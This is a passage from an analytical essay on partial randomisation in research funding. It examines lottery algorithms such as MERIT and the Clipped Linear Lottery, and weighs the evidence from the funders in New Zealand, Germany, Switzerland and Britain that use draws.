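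Their algorithm, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), starts from an interval of plausible quality for each proposal and makes no assumption about which values in it are more likely. The interval could run from the lowest to the highest reviewer score, or it could be the range of averages that results from leaving out one reviewer at a time. The algorithm then works in four steps.

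1. It compares the intervals. If A's lies entirely above B's, A is better. If they overlap, the order is open, and every ranking consistent with these comparisons counts as possible.
2. It searches for the set of winning chances, adding up to the $k$ available awards, that gives the best result under the least favourable ranking. The result is the expected number of winners who truly belong in the top $k$:

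$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i} p_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\sigma(i)\le k\}$$

Here $p_i$ is proposal $i$'s chance of winning, and $\sigma(i)$ is its place in a possible ranking $\sigma$.

3. It shifts chances from clearly worse proposals to clearly better ones. If A is clearly better than B, and their chances are 0.7 and 0.2, it moves the 0.2 to A. It stops when, in every such pair, the better proposal is certain to win or the worse one is certain to lose.
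4. It draws exactly $k$ winners with those chances.

There are far too many possible rankings to check one by one. The software starts with a few constraints, looks for the rankings under which the current solution performs worst, adds them as constraints, and repeats until it finds none that would make the solution meaningfully worse. This took less than five minutes on a laptop for more than 11,000 candidates.

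The third step ensures what Goldberg and colleagues call ex post validity, which means that a clearly worse proposal never wins while a clearly better one loses. An ordinary draw above a threshold can violate it. If proposals A and B both clear the threshold and A's interval lies entirely above B's, B can still win while A loses.

Under MERIT, a novel proposal that every reviewer marks down gets a narrow, low interval and has little chance of funding. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a funder worried about prejudice against original ideas could estimate its size with controlled experiments and build it into the intervals. If the penalty were half a point, the funder could raise the top of each unconventional proposal's interval by that much, which may put some in the draw that would otherwise be rejected outright. The funder would have to fix a measure of unconventionality in advance,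 and applicants would soon learn what counts as unconventional.

In simulations based on a standard model of strict and generous reviewers, MERIT found about as many of the truly best proposals as the Swiss rule did. Judged by the least favourable ranking, it found up to 19 percentage points more of the top group, as expected, because it optimizes that measure. On the Swiss foundation's own data from 2020, the two hardly differed. MERIT would have put 3.4% of the 353 proposals in a draw, each with a 50% chance of funding, and the Swiss rule 3.7%, each with a 54% chance. The methods differed more on papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. With one type of interval, the chances MERIT assigned ranged from 0.16 to 0.83, while the Swiss rule gave every paper in the pool 0.20.

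Under both methods, a larger budget can reduce an applicant's chance of funding. Suppose proposals 1 and 2 are tied for best, 1 is clearly better than 3 and 4, and 2 overlaps with both 3 and 4. With one award, proposals 1 and 2 each have a chance of one half. With two awards, proposal 1 is sure to win and the other three have equal chances at the second award, so proposal 2's chance falls to one third. In the Swiss data, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 would have cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.52 under the Swiss rule. MERIT can avoid this with an extra constraint, but its worst-case result becomes somewhat worse.

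### The Clipped Linear Lottery

An equal-chance draw still has an arbitrary cutoff, now between the candidates who enter the draw and those who don't. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues' 2026 paper, eight candidates compete for two awards. The best wins outright, and the next two each have a one-half chance of the other award. If one reviewer raises the fourth-placed candidate's score by a point, that candidate enters the draw. Their chance jumps from zero to one third, and the other two candidates' chances each fall from one half to one third.

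To see how large such jumps can be with real scores, they changed one review at a time by one point and recorded the largest effect on a candidate's chance of selection. On papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, a one-point change could shift that chance by more than 0.3 under both MERIT and the Swiss rule. On the Swiss grant data, with 10% of proposals winning, the largest shift was 0.47 under MERIT and 0.92 under the Swiss rule.

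These are the worst cases a search found, so a typical one-point change probably matters much less. The conference figures come from a simulated competition for speaking slots among accepted papers, and the tests of the Swiss rule used leave-one-out intervals instead of the model-based ones that the Swiss method prescribes. A strict cutoff would do no better, because under it one point can move a proposal's chance of funding from 0 to 1. Still, a jump of 0.3 defeats much of the purpose of a lottery introduced to stop tiny score differences from deciding people's careers.

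Goldberg and colleagues' remedy is the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which a proposal's chance rises in a straight line with its score.

1. Average each proposal's reviews and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a slope, which sets how quickly the chance of winning rises with the score.
3. Multiply each score by the slope and add the same constant to all of them.
4. Clip the results, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
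5. Adjust the constant until the clipped numbers add up to the number of awards. They are the chances of winning.
6. Draw exactly that many winners with those chances.

In their example, four candidates compete for two awards and the slope is 2. A constant of −0.6 makes the chances add up to two, the number of awards, and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The lowest-scoring candidate loses, the top one wins, and the middle two, who scored 0.4 and 0.7, compete for the other award. To run the draw, a funder can lay the chances end to end in that order along a line two units long, pick a random number between 0 and 1, and fund the candidates at that point and at the point one unit further on. A number below 0.2 selects the candidate with the 0.2 chance, and any other number selects the one with the 0.8 chance. The top candidate always wins because their chance fills the whole second unit.

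Suppose the other two candidates scored 0.2 and 0.9, and the candidate who scored 0.4 now scores 0.5. The constant becomes −0.7, and the two middle candidates' chances become 0.3 and 0.7. Nobody's chance changes by more than 0.1.

The slope is the main decision. A flat slope brings nearly everyone into the draw, and a steep one comes close to a strict cut. In a call with 100 proposals, 20 awards and four reviews per proposal on a nine-point scale, a slope of 2 means that a one-point change in one review moves that proposal's chance of funding by at most about 6 percentage points. In the worst case, according to a bound that Goldberg and colleagues prove, the winners' average score could be 0.8 points below that of the 20 top-scoring proposals. This comparison treats the reviewers' scores as correct, including their penalty for novelty. Goldberg and colleagues also show that, at this success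 rate, no equally stable procedure could guarantee a worst-case loss more than 20% smaller.

The method gains this stability by giving up the guarantee of ex post validity, which means that a clearly worse proposal never wins ahead of a clearly better one. In the four-candidate example, the candidate who scored 0.4 beats the one who scored 0.7 in one draw out of five, even if the reviewers were sure of the difference. With a slope of 2, the method has both properties if every proposal's interval of plausible quality extends at least 0.25 on each side of its average score. No funder appears to have tested whether applicants find such odds fairer than an equal-chance draw, or whether panels deliberate less. Goldberg and colleagues list both as open questions.

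A Clipped Linear Lottery could raise a proposal's chance of funding from 0 at about the pool's average score to 1 at two standard deviations above it. In the model of novel proposals, this lottery would fund 51% of the good conventional proposals and 34% of the good novel ones, close to the figures for a strict cutoff. A flatter slope would narrow the gap between the two groups but lower both percentages.

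## New Zealand's Explorer Grants and the trial built on them

The Health Research Council, New Zealand's main government funder of health research, has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013, and was the first major government funder to use one. Each grant is worth up to NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over at most two years, and the scheme takes about 2% of the council's annual spending. It is meant for "transformative" ideas that are too new for the council's larger grants, which require a clear rationale and supporting data. A panel removes the proposals that don't qualify, and all the others, including outstanding ones, have the same chance in the draw.

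### The screen and the draw

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the procedure up to 2019. Applications ran to six pages and did not name the applicants. Three panel members read each one and voted yes or no on whether it was potentially transformative and whether it was viable. A potentially transformative proposal could radically change what is known or open a new path, was probably untested, and was not the next step in existing work. A viable proposal had an idea and methods that could work, a suitable research environment, and a team that could make enough progress within the grant's term.

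Proposals with at least two yes votes entered the pool. The council gave each a random number in Excel and funded them in ascending order until the money ran out.

| Round | Applications | Declined by panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
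| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

After the first round, the draw decided few applications. Over the seven rounds, panels rejected 78% of applications, and another 8% lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018 the council could afford every proposal its panels passed. From 2014 on, a proposal that passed the panels had a 77% chance of funding.

How unconventional work fared therefore depended mostly on the panels. The first criterion favours such work, since panel members have to vote against a proposal for being too ordinary. But they can still penalise novelty under the viability criterion. An Explorer panel with the same doubts as Capecchi's NIH reviewers would have voted down his gene-targeting project as not viable.

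Majority voting protects a proposal against one sceptic but not against a doubt that most reviewers share. If each of three panel members independently votes yes with probability $p$, the proposal passes with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. A proposal that 70% of suitable reviewers would support passes 78% of the time, and one that 30% would support passes 22% of the time.

### The scheme in 2026

The scheme still runs and still includes the draw. In the 2026 round, seven University of Auckland projects won just over NZ$1 million in total, according to the university's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026). The terms have changed, however, as the Health Research Council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) set out.

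Proposals must now meet a third criterion, that the research is likely to advance Māori health. Lead investigators may submit one application each, down from two in 2025. The grant may also cover salaries and overheads, which it could not in 2025. The maximum is still NZ$150,000, so a team that spends some of the grant on these has less left for the research.

The screening has changed too. Under the Health Research Council's *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024), proposals with three favourable assessments went straight into the pool, while those that split the assessors generally went to a committee meeting. Any committee member could also "rescue" a proposal that would otherwise have missed the meeting. In 2026 the council replaced the meeting with an online vote by three assessors. A majority is enough, and applicants get no feedback. A proposal with two favourable votes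 now enters the pool without discussion, but one with a single favourable vote can no longer be reconsidered at a meeting.

Two other rules fit poorly with a scheme for untested ideas. The council withdraws applications for basic research that looks only at biological mechanisms, unless they show a pathway to better health outcomes or a better health system. The draw also produces only a recommendation, because the council's governing body takes government priorities into account when giving final approval to the randomly ordered list. The Health Research Council's *Research Investment Plan 2026/27* (2026) relaxes these constraints somewhat by exempting the 2027 Explorer round from the council's research priorities, because the council wants unconventional ideas from any field. The council expects to make 10 to 12 awards in that round.

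It is unclear what happens after that, because the government plans to abolish the council. A new body, Research Funding New Zealand, will take over the council's health research funding, according to a Ministry of Health notice in eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026). *A new funding strategy for the science system*, a web page last updated in May 2026 by MBIE, the ministry in charge of science policy, gives no date for the transfer and mentions no plan to suspend the council's rounds. In October the council was still working out how its current and future rounds would fit the government's new investment plans.

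### What applicants thought of it

The council emailed 325 survey invitations to people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and received 126 replies (39%). It surveyed the 2013–2018 applicants in September 2018, when they knew their results, and the 2019 applicants the following January, before they knew theirs. Ten people were in both groups and got two invitations, and seven of them answered twice. The response rate was 30% for the 2013–2018 group and 68% for the 2019 group. Within the earlier group, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of applicants the panel had declined.

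Of the 126 respondents, 63% supported the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, with the rest unsure. For other types of grant, 40% supported a lottery and 37% opposed it. Ten respondents suggested in their comments that other schemes should fund standout applications directly and choose by lottery among the remaining fundable ones.

The answers varied with people's own results. The first table row below covers the lottery in this scheme, and the second covers extending it to other schemes.

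| Share answering yes | Won the draw (23 people) | Lost the draw (5) | Declined by panel (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Lottery acceptable for other grants | 57% | 0% | 25% |

People who lost the draw know best how a lottery can harm an applicant, but only five of them replied, too few to draw much from. The number of winners who replied matters more because it inflates the overall figure. Weighting each group's answers by its share of the 2013–2018 applicants lowers support for the Explorer lottery in those rounds from 55% to about 50%. Support was 74% among the 2019 applicants, who still had a chance of winning. Some of that gap may come from the difference in response rates, but a funder that wants to know whether applicants will tolerate a lottery should probably ask them again after the results come out.

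The survey offers little sign that the lottery led people to propose different work. When asked whether knowing about the lottery had affected how they approached or wrote their application, 69% of respondents said no and 25% said yes. The question did not distinguish a change of topic from a change of wording. One person who answered yes had concentrated on showing that the project met the transformative criterion, knowing that the panel would not rank proposals. The survey covered only applicants, so it could not show whether the lottery had attracted or deterred anyone else. The council also advertises the scheme for transformative ideas, so it might have received unusual proposals without a lottery.

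Three-quarters of respondents spent as much time on the application as they would have without a lottery. Several explained that they still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. Applications typically took about ten days, so with seven applications for every award, applicants spent roughly 70 days writing per grant.

### The trial

Barnett argued in 2016 that lotteries would make it possible to measure what research funding achieves, and the Explorer Grants let him do so. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. All 88 had proposals that passed the panel, and the study compared those who won funding in the draw with those who did not.

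The team reported the results as rate ratios, which divide the funded group's rate of output by the unfunded group's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.95 for publications (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and 1.06 for citations (0.79 to 1.43). They concluded that the grants had no clear impact on research output.

These intervals are wide. If the unfunded researchers published ten papers each during the follow-up, the best estimate for the funded researchers would be 9.5 papers, but anything from 6.7 to 13.9 is reasonably compatible with the data. The grant could have cut output by a third or raised it by almost 40%. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, an analysis of NIH applications from 1980 to 2000, estimated that R01 grants raised publications by about 7% over five years and postdoctoral fellowships by about 20%. Both effects fall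 well within the New Zealand interval.

The width of the interval also gives a rough idea of how many researchers a conclusive trial would need. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the publication result is about

$$\frac{\ln 1.39 - \ln 0.67}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.19$$

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect whose logarithm is about 2.8 times the standard error. This trial could therefore reliably detect only an increase of about 70% or more, which would be a remarkably large effect for a NZ$150,000 grant. With everything else the same, detecting a 20% increase would take about 720 researchers, and a 7% increase about 5,200. But the panels passed only 86 proposals in the first seven rounds.

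The trial also needed a comparison group of fundable applicants who lost the draw, and the scheme produced few of them. Twice by 2019, every fundable proposal in a round won, so the round added nobody to the group. Follow-up was also short, so a researcher with a two-year grant and 3.8 years of follow-up has less than two years after the grant ends to publish the results and collect citations.

Barnett acknowledged on the blog Median Watch that the trial was smaller than the team had hoped and that repeat applications had complicated it. The council lets people reapply regardless of earlier results, and the 394 applications came from about 315 people. Someone who loses the draw in 2014 may win it in 2017. If analysts keep that person in the unfunded group, any effect of the money looks smaller than it is. If they move the person to the funded group in 2017, the groups no longer differ only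 by chance, because people who keep applying have more chances to win and may well be more productive anyway. Observations of the same person before and after the grant are also not independent, so the trial contains less information than the number of applications suggests.

Philip Clarke, another member of the team, called the results "inconclusive" in a note published by Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre and described the trial as a proof of concept. The paper took two years to get through peer review. According to Barnett, reviewers proposed four alternatives for the main outcome data and asked the team to drop an outcome it had specified in advance. The team had published its protocol beforehand, so readers can check that it did not pick the outcome after seeing the results.

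### Testing the money or testing the lottery

Because winners and losers came from the same pool, the trial estimates the value of a grant to a typical proposal in that pool. Even a much larger trial would not show whether a lottery is a good way to choose projects, because that requires a comparison with the proposals another procedure would have picked.

Suppose four researchers enter a draw for two grants. A grant would let A and B write four extra papers each but would make no difference to C and D. If the draw were repeated many times, the funded researchers would write two more papers each, on average, than the unfunded ones. Each round of the draw would therefore produce four extra papers on average, compared with eight from a panel that chose A and B and none from a panel that chose C and D. The trial's result would be the same with either panel, so it can't show whether the draw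 beats the panel.

The trial's result would bear on the choice of selection procedure only if the grants made no difference to anyone in the pool, because then it would not matter, at least for output, who received them. But an average effect of zero could also come from grants that helped some researchers and distracted others, and the New Zealand data are too sparse to distinguish these possibilities.

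Publication and citation counts are also a poor way to judge this scheme. A project that properly tested a radical hypothesis and found it false might produce one little-cited paper, even though the scheme is meant to fund such tests.

The council could use the votes it already collects to study panel judgment. Some proposals enter the pool with three yes votes and others with two, and the draw ignores this difference, so the funded proposals in each group are a random sample of that group. If the unanimous choices did clearly better once funded, a funder would have a reason to rank proposals within the pool, or at least to give unanimous ones better odds. Equal odds would be easier to defend if those with two yes votes did as well or better. With 56 grants in the first seven rounds, only a large difference would be detectable.

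## Lotteries in Germany, Switzerland and Britain

The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, used both a panel and a draw to select from the same proposals in four rounds of its "Experiment!" programme. This allowed a direct comparison of the two methods, which was not possible in the New Zealand trial. The evidence on the other German, Swiss and British schemes comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons, which are easier to misread.

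### Jury and drum at the Volkswagen Foundation

"Experiment!" ran from 2013 to 2021 and paid up to €120,000 for at most 18 months of work on a risky idea in the natural sciences, engineering or the life sciences. Röbbecke and Simon evaluated the programme for the foundation and reported on it in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (2023). Applicants sent an anonymous sketch of at most three pages and one page assessing their own idea. The foundation did not want the preliminary work that NIH study sections like to see, and it accepted that projects might fail.

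Until 2016 a small jury of generalists chose all the winners. From 2017 the selection had three steps, according to Knoke's article for the foundation, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*.

1. The foundation's staff checked the applications against the programme's criteria and made a shortlist of 80 to 120.
2. Two jurors with relevant expertise assessed each shortlisted proposal. The jury then met, decided which proposals were fundable and picked the best 15 to 20.
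3. All the fundable proposals went into a real lottery drum, including the ones the jury had just picked. The foundation drew the same number again while its legal adviser watched.

Each juror also had a "joker" for putting forward one project on which the jury could not agree, which resembles a golden ticket.

The four rounds before the foundation introduced the draw produced 67 awards from 2,303 applications, and the four after it produced 117 from 2,748. The success rate rose from 2.9% to 4.3%, mainly because the foundation also roughly doubled the awards per round at that point.

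Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023), in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?*, point out that staff rejected more than three-quarters of applications in the first step, before the jury saw any, and ask whether staff can do this consistently. The criteria favoured ideas that were radically new or challenged accepted knowledge. But if staff wrongly rejected an unusual but sound idea, it never reached the jury or the lottery.

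Comparing the jury's choices with the lottery winners is a good experiment because both came from the same pool in the same year, so any difference between them reflects the jury's judgment, apart from luck. Knoke quotes Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, as saying that 60% of projects in each group had led to publications and that the groups did not differ in patent applications or articles. She concluded that the foundation had not lowered quality by pursuing diversity and fairness.

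The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the 117 awards split evenly, each group had about 58 projects, and two equal observed rates of 60% would be compatible with a true gap of up to 18 percentage points in either direction. A comparison of this size would almost certainly miss a difference as small as the one Li and Agha found between better- and worse-scored NIH grants.

Overlap between the groups also makes them look more alike. If the lottery drew from 60 proposals, 15 of which the jury had picked, about a quarter of the lottery winners would also be jury picks. Unless the analysts removed them, these projects count in both groups.

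Publication is also as poor a measure here as it was for New Zealand's Explorer Grants. The foundation's own review of its programmes, VolkswagenStiftung (2023), was more cautious than Bischler. It concluded that the lottery's effect on project quality could not yet be judged, because many results were still unpublished and an indicator that gave credit for null results was hard to define. By 2025 Bischler was describing the two groups' publications, patents, later funding and careers as very similar, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a summary of her talk by DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment. The summary gives no figures. The evidence suggests that the jury's choices did not do dramatically better than a random fundable proposal, but it can't exclude a moderate advantage.

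Nobody seems to have compared the novelty of the two groups, although it would have been fairly easy. The foundation had three-page sketches of every project, which outside readers could have rated for unconventionality without knowing which route each project had taken. Röbbecke and Simon relied on the grantees' own descriptions. More than 80% said their project opened up new methods, but they may have been inclined to say so because they had just won grants for proposing something new.

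The evaluators surveyed researchers who had won grants between 2013 and 2019, and 123 of the 165 they contacted responded. Of these, 77% thought lotteries encourage applications for risky research and 74% thought lotteries give such research a better chance. But 70% also saw a danger that lotteries would choose lower-quality projects, and 53% expected a grant awarded by lottery to bring less prestige. About 40% of the grants in those years were awarded before the draw was introduced, so many respondents had not been through it. The evaluators lacked the resources to survey rejected applicants. Knoke gives higher figures for the two statements about risky research (84% and 80%), which match those that Mutz and colleagues cite from an early survey of only 25 grantees.

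Several of the 37 grantees interviewed said that the short application suited risky work because it focused on the idea, whereas other funders wanted methods, milestones and earlier publications. One described building a safe component into every ordinary proposal. The foundation had used the short anonymous format since 2013, four years before the first draw, so if the programme's projects were unusual, the format may explain this better than the lottery does.

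The foundation presents diversity as the lottery's clearest success. According to Knoke, women won one award in six before 2017 (about 11 of 67) and one in four afterwards (about 29 of 117). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The cause of the rise is also not obvious. The jury read anonymous proposals in both periods, so it could not have marked women down for their names. Knoke attributes the rise to early-career researchers, who gained from the draw and include more women. If so, the jury must have favoured senior applicants without knowing who they were, perhaps because experienced researchers write more persuasive sketches. A cleaner test would compare the share of women among the jury's picks with the share among those drawn by lot in the same rounds.

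### A German draw before anyone writes a proposal

The Stiftung Innovation in der Hochschullehre (StIL, Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education), which distributes federal money for improving university teaching, tried a lottery-first scheme. Its Freiraum ("open space") programme offers up to €400,000 over two years. In 2023 and 2024, anyone eligible could submit an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters. StIL removed duplicates, drew 500 at random, and gave the winners seven weeks to write a full proposal of 9,000 characters. Reviewers scored the full proposals, and a committee chose from them.

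Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied three rounds of the programme in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. Their abstract reports a 10% increase in submissions from women, a 23% increase in funded projects from women, and 68% lower costs. These figures are hard to interpret without their baselines.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | First come, first served | Lottery | Lottery |
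| Eligible applicants | 655 | 4,622 | 5,792 |
| Applicants with a full proposal | 655 | 481 | 461 |
| Reviewers per proposal | One peer, one student | Two peers, one student | Two peers, one student |
| Applicants funded | 234 | 174 | 152 |
| Women's share of applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women's share of those funded | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Women funded (from the two rows above) | 89 | 81 | 72 |

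The increases of 10% and 23% are relative rises in women's share. Women's share of the people funded rose from 38.0% to 46.6% and then 47.4%, about nine percentage points. The number of women funded fell from 89 to 72 because StIL funded fewer people each year. The number of women who applied rose far more than 10%, roughly tenfold by 2024, but the 2022 applicants had to write a whole proposal and the later ones only a paragraph or two.

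The baseline for these shares is a single round in 2022, when StIL accepted the first 600 proposals and closed the portal. This first-come, first-served procedure favoured people who heard about the money early and could drop other work to apply. If women are less often in that position, almost any other procedure could have raised their share, including ordinary peer review with a normal deadline. The 2022 round was also the programme's first, and StIL added a second peer reviewer the following year.

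The draw cannot explain all of the gain in women's share of winners, because on average it leaves the mix of applicants unchanged. Women's share of applicants rose by about four percentage points, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. The rest arose after the draw, when people wrote their proposals and reviewers judged them. At that stage, women did slightly worse in 2022 than their share of applications would suggest, and slightly better in the lottery years. The extra reviewer may have helped, or the difference may have been luck.

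For the awards, Luebber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in one direction only, and got p-values of 0.047 and 0.043. The usual two-tailed test would roughly double these, putting each year's result above the conventional 0.05 limit. Pooling the two lottery rounds gives stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Something probably changed between 2022 and the later rounds, but with only one round without the lottery for comparison, the study cannot show how much of the change was due to the lottery.

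The cost estimate uses a different baseline, a conventional competition that StIL never ran. Luebber and colleagues surveyed applicants and reviewers in 2024 about how long the process had taken.

| Task | Average time reported |
|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 6.1 hours for the applicant, 4.6 for collaborators |
| Full proposal | 39 hours for the applicant, 33 for collaborators |
| One review | 1.9 hours |

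The researchers asked applicants how sure they were that they would have submitted a full proposal directly, and used each answer as the probability that the applicant would have entered a conventional competition. They valued an hour of work at €40 and ran 1,000 simulations of each procedure. The lottery-first round cost €4.19 million on average, and the hypothetical conventional one cost €13.13 million, about a quarter of the €50 million budget.

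The result depends heavily on that question. A full proposal costs about €3,000 to write and review at these rates, so a total of €13.13 million implies around 4,300 proposals, from some 70% of the people who had expressed interest. Fewer than 4% of these proposals would have won funding. People are more likely to say they would have written a proposal than to spend 72 hours of their own and their colleagues' time on one with such odds, and the question did not mention the odds. The survey also had a response rate of about 16%, and Luebber and colleagues note that highly motivated applicants may be overrepresented. The lottery would still be cheaper under fairly pessimistic assumptions, as long as more than about 1,400 of the 6,033 applicants would have written full proposals.

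The lottery was not clearly cheaper than the procedure it replaced. At the same rates, 600 full proposals with one peer and one student reviewer each would cost about €1.8 million, less than half the cost of the lottery round. But the 2022 race also wasted the work of people who were still drafting when the portal closed. About 800 abandoned drafts would have made the two procedures equally expensive. That many is possible, since thousands of people applied a year later.

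Expressions of interest took up a surprisingly large share of the time spent applying. The 6,033 submitted took almost 11 hours each, or about 65,000 hours in total, compared with 36,000 hours for 500 full proposals. Overall, applicants and their collaborators spent about 660 hours per award. A funder that wants to save applicants' time should keep the first step as short as it can, perhaps a name and a checkbox, though that would probably attract more entries.

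Applicants saw the reduced workload as the lottery's main advantage. Asked to compare it with conventional review at a similar overall success rate, 84% preferred the lottery for workload, but only 35% for fairness and 25% for the likely quality of the funded projects. Overall, they split almost evenly, with 49.6% preferring the lottery and 47.8% conventional review. Reviewers were also almost evenly split, and said the proposals were about as good as they had expected.

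Luebber and colleagues were not allowed to read the proposals, so they could not assess quality, and they did not measure novelty. These are also teaching grants, for which correctness matters much less than it does for research findings. If a research funder copied the scheme with StIL's 2024 odds, the good conventional proposal from the earlier example might win about 6% of the time, and the equally good novel one, which reviewers mark down by half a standard deviation, about 4%. If reviewers instead chose the same number of winners from all the entrants, the figures would be about 17% and 7%. The lottery would greatly narrow the gap but fund fewer proposals of both kinds.

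### Swiss ties

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses lots far more sparingly. It piloted them in its Postdoc.Mobility fellowships from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed them in all its funding schemes since 2021. Evaluators may draw lots only when they can find no objective way to separate proposals very close to the funding line. According to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, someone writes the proposals' numbers on slips of paper, puts each slip in an opaque capsule, and draws the capsules one by one from a clear bowl. The order of drawing determines the ranking. The foundation films the draw and tells applicants in their decision letters if lots decided the outcome.

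The foundation first used lots for project grants in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering in March 2021, when 9 of 278 proposals (about 3%) entered a draw. Goldberg and colleagues calculated a similar share by applying the Swiss ranking rule to grant data from 2020. More recent counts are hard to find, but lots probably still decide only a few per cent of Swiss proposals, unless panels have become much more willing to declare ties.

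A draw of that size changes very little. In the March 2021 draw, a panel forced to choose among the nine proposals could have differed from the lottery on at most four awards, however many of the nine were funded, and probably on fewer.

The SNSF argues that drawing lots is fairer because unconscious attitudes to an applicant's background, interdisciplinary work or risk may sway evaluators when they choose between equal proposals. This is plausible, and a lottery gives unconventional proposals some protection once they are tied, but it doesn't help those that the same attitudes have already pushed below the tie.

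The SNSF says that it evaluated the fellowship pilot in depth before extending it, and that people generally accepted the decisions. It reports nothing about what the winners or losers went on to do. Comparing them would hardly be feasible, because detecting even a large improvement would require about 200 projects per group, which would take more than 40 rounds like that of March 2021. Novelty would be easier to study, since the foundation could rate all the tied proposals at once, but it does not mention doing so.

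### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run the widest of these post-review draws since 2022, for its Small Research Grants. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a lottery then chooses among all that do. About 60% pass. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, from about 600 a round to over 1,100 in the latest. The Academy has extended the trial, initially planned for three years, to 2028. In autumn 2024 it also began using the method for seed funding in its early-career network.

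The Academy's main evidence for the extension is that applicants and winners became more diverse.

| Group | Applications before | Awards before | Applications after | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

In both groups the share of awards rose by about as much as the share of applications. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change. The draw gives equal odds, so if the gap is more than luck and rounding, it arises when the Fellows apply the threshold. The lottery seems to have changed who wins by changing who applies. The share of awards going to researchers who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%, and the number of applications from outside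 those places did not change.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, attribute about 500 additional applicants a year to the Academy's introduction of a lottery for its small grants. To separate the lottery's effect from any general rise in applications, they used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the small grants with the change in the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships. Numbers rose in all the demographic groups they analysed, most steeply among Asian and British Asian researchers. The reported fall in white applicants was presumably a fall in their share of the total.

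The design assumes that without the lottery, applications to the small grants and the fellowships would have moved in parallel. The two schemes attract different people, and a fellowship usually replaces a salary while a small grant pays for a project, so a squeeze on university research budgets, for instance, could have increased applications to the small grants alone. But it would be hard to attribute all 500 extra applicants, on a base of about 600, to such factors.

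If the Academy made the same number of awards, the 70% rise in applications means that applicants as a group now spend about 70% more time writing for each award, unless applications became quicker to write. The Academy also hoped to reduce the burden on its assessors. Someone still has to check every application against the threshold, so the time spent on each must fall by about 40% before the total falls. Anna Vignoles, the director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says that the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers. That may well be true, but neither she nor the Academy says how many hours reviewers spend.

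Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of applicants could broaden the "diversity of ideas" in research. That is possible, but they counted people and did not measure ideas. A more varied group of applicants may still submit conventional proposals, especially if they expect Fellows to judge them by the usual standards. The Academy has applications from before and after 2022 and could compare them to look for an effect on ideas. Nobody has yet reported doing this, or checking whether findings from these grants hold up.

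The Academy's vice-president, Margot Finn, said that grants last up to two years, so a three-year trial had been too short to collect complete data on later results. The extension should help. Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, who worked on the New Zealand trial, are also analysing the British data. The British scheme is much better suited to a trial than New Zealand's. If 60% of 1,100 applications pass, about 660 enter the draw in a round, whereas the New Zealand panels passed 86 in seven rounds. A few British rounds would give enough winners and losers to detect a moderate effect of the funding. To learn how well the lottery selects applications, the Academy would also need its Fellows to rank a sample of those that pass, and would have to keep the rankings sealed until the results came in.

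### The Metascience Unit's doubts

Ten weeks after the Academy announced its extension, the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* gave a less positive assessment of partial randomization (PR). The unit, which works across the science ministry and the national funder UKRI, ran simulations and trials of PR and judged the evidence "insufficient to suggest that PR is a highly impactful and effective tool".

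The unit defines partial randomization as a lottery among fundable applications near the budget cutoff. That describes the Swiss procedure much better than the British Academy's, where most applications enter the draw, or StIL's, where all of them do. For a draw among near-ties, the verdict is almost what the design implies, because a procedure that can change at most four awards in a round of 278 proposals was unlikely to have a large impact on science.

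In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe reports that the unit's reasons concern the cutoff. Deciding which applications count as tied takes effort and has its own selection problems. Two applications that differ by 0.2 of a mark can still be ranked, so perhaps the difference means something. If a funder treats 0.2 as meaningless, Coe asks, why not one mark, or ten?

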